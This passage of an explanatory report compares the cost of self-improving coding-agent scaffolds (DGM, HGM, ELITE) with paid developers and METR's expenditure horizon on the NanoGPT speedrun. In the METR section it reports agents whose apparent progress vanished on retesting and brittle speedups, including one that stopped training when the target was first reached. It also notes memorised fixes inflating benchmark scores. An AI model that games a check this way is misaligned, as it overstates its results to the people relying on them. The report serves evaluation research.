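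The two methods can give opposite answers for the DGM. If its evolved agent costs three times as much to run as the starting agent and solves 2.5 times as many tasks, each solved task costs more, so the evolved agent never breaks even by El and colleagues' measure. If each solved task is worth $75, however, it breaks even after about 2,030 tasks. El and colleagues' measure suits a user who has plenty of tasks to choose from and can discard failures cheaply. A user who needs particular bugs fixed has to pay a developer for each one the agent fails to fix, so a higher success rate can be worth a higher cost per solved task.

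An automatically designed agent can also be cheaper to run. *MetaAgent* (2025) reports that its automatically designed systems used fewer tokens per task than the human-designed MetaGPT, though the comparison covers only 11 machine-learning and software tasks. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved a scaffold on one benchmark and then tested it on another, SWE-bench Verified. It solved only two more of the 500 tasks than the starting scaffold, but it used 461,000 tokens per task instead of 526,000. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that saves 13 cents per task, so a $1,000 self-improvement run would pay for itself through token savings alone after about 7,700 tasks.

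### What people would charge for the same improvement

Zhang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that a DGM run may be more efficient than paying specialised AI developers, because it improves the agent without human intervention. At $150 an hour, $22,000 would pay for 147 hours of a developer's time, or just under four working weeks. An experienced engineer might well have added a string-replacement editor and a retry step in that time, but no experiment shows what score the resulting agent would have reached.

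METR made this kind of comparison for a different problem in July 2026, when it proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The definition assumes that agents run out of useful ideas faster than people do.

METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. Two leading contributors told METR in interviews that six of their improvements took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours per percent. A language model also estimated the work behind each contribution, and its estimates came to about 16 hours per percent after METR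 corrected them against the interviews. METR rounds the cost to $2,500 per one-percent speedup.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chip costs for their experiments, to improve a record from March 2026. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, with a confirmed speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%. At the human rate, a 1.5% speedup would cost $3,750, so an agent that needed its whole $10,000 budget to achieve it would cost much more than a person.

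These agents rewrote a training program, not themselves, so the horizons don't measure self-improvement. But some of METR's findings are relevant to best-so-far curves. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but METR found no improvement over the starting record when it retested their final programs. The contest's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He would have rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target.

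The horizon is uncertain because it depends on what people would spend to gain a percent. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people could gain a percent for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it took them $10,000. METR's estimate of $2,500 leaves out the papers that inspired some contributions and much of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas, so the true price is probably higher. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains for the agents.

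The same method could help decide when to stop a DGM run. If an engineer could add a point to the SWE-bench score for $900, or six hours' work, it would have made sense to stop the search at agent 24 and hire the engineer, because each point cost at most $630 up to then and at least $955 afterwards. METR describes this as using the agent until another dollar spent on it gains no more than a dollar spent on a person.

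### How far newer models have overtaken the evolved scaffolds

A scaffold may not stay useful long enough to reach its break-even point. Several later runs started near or above the 50% at which the DGM finished:

| Run | Model solving the tasks | SWE-bench Verified tasks | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
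| HGM, longer run | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | GPT-5.4 | 500 | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Different starting scaffolds account for some of the rise. The two HGM runs used the same model to solve tasks, but their starting scores differ by 13 points because both the scaffold and the tasks changed. The last row is harder to explain this way because Lin and colleagues started with a scaffold whose only tool was a shell, while the DGM's starting agent also had an editor.

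The newer model's lead also remains after adjusting for the mix of tasks. Lin and colleagues' starting agent, which used a newer model and a simpler scaffold than the DGM's best agent, solved 79.2% of the Django tasks, 68.2% of the Sphinx tasks and 54.5% of the Astropy tasks. Weighted by the DGM's mix of those projects, its score is about 75%, which is about 25 points higher than that of the DGM's best agent. Some of this lead may come from memorised fixes, which OpenAI found in several recent models.

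The newer models can also be far cheaper to use. Xia and colleagues paid $0.04 per task to run mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini. Someone still running the DGM's best agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pay over a hundred times as much per task for a lower score.

The scaffold still matters with a newer model. With the MGM's starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the smaller Qwen model, and it came close only with the evolved scaffold. Harder tasks also leave more room for improvement. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the starting agent solved 60.0% of 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The DGM raised this to 86.7%, the HGM to 88.3%, and the paper's own method, ELITE, to 85.6%.

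ELITE may also make frequent replacement more affordable. It makes several edits to the same agent, compares the resulting code and combines the compatible edits, without testing any of the new agents on benchmark tasks. Ren and colleagues report that its run took about a ninth of the DGM's time and a third of the HGM's. If cost fell in the same proportion as time, it would take fewer tasks to recover the cost of the run.

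The gain from an evolved scaffold seems to depend more on how many fixable failures remain than on the model's age. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 17.1 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing. On τ³-Bench, GPT-5.4 gained 14.5 points and Qwen only 1.1, because Qwen had started at 93.5%. These figures use the highest score reached during each search, so they probably overstate the gains.

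In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold evolved with a weaker Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini gained only 9.2 points to Qwen's 48.8, but the scaffold removed 59% of Gemini's failures, compared with 69% of Qwen's, so most of the benefit carried over. Even so, Gemini did better with the original scaffold than Qwen did with the evolved one.

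A user who expects to switch to a new model therefore has to estimate how many tasks the scaffold will handle before the switch. If a replacement arrives after six months, the user in the 2,030-task example would have to run about 340 tasks a month to break even. The scaffold may still help the new model, as the DGM's scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but any further saving depends on its advantage over the best scaffold already available for that model.
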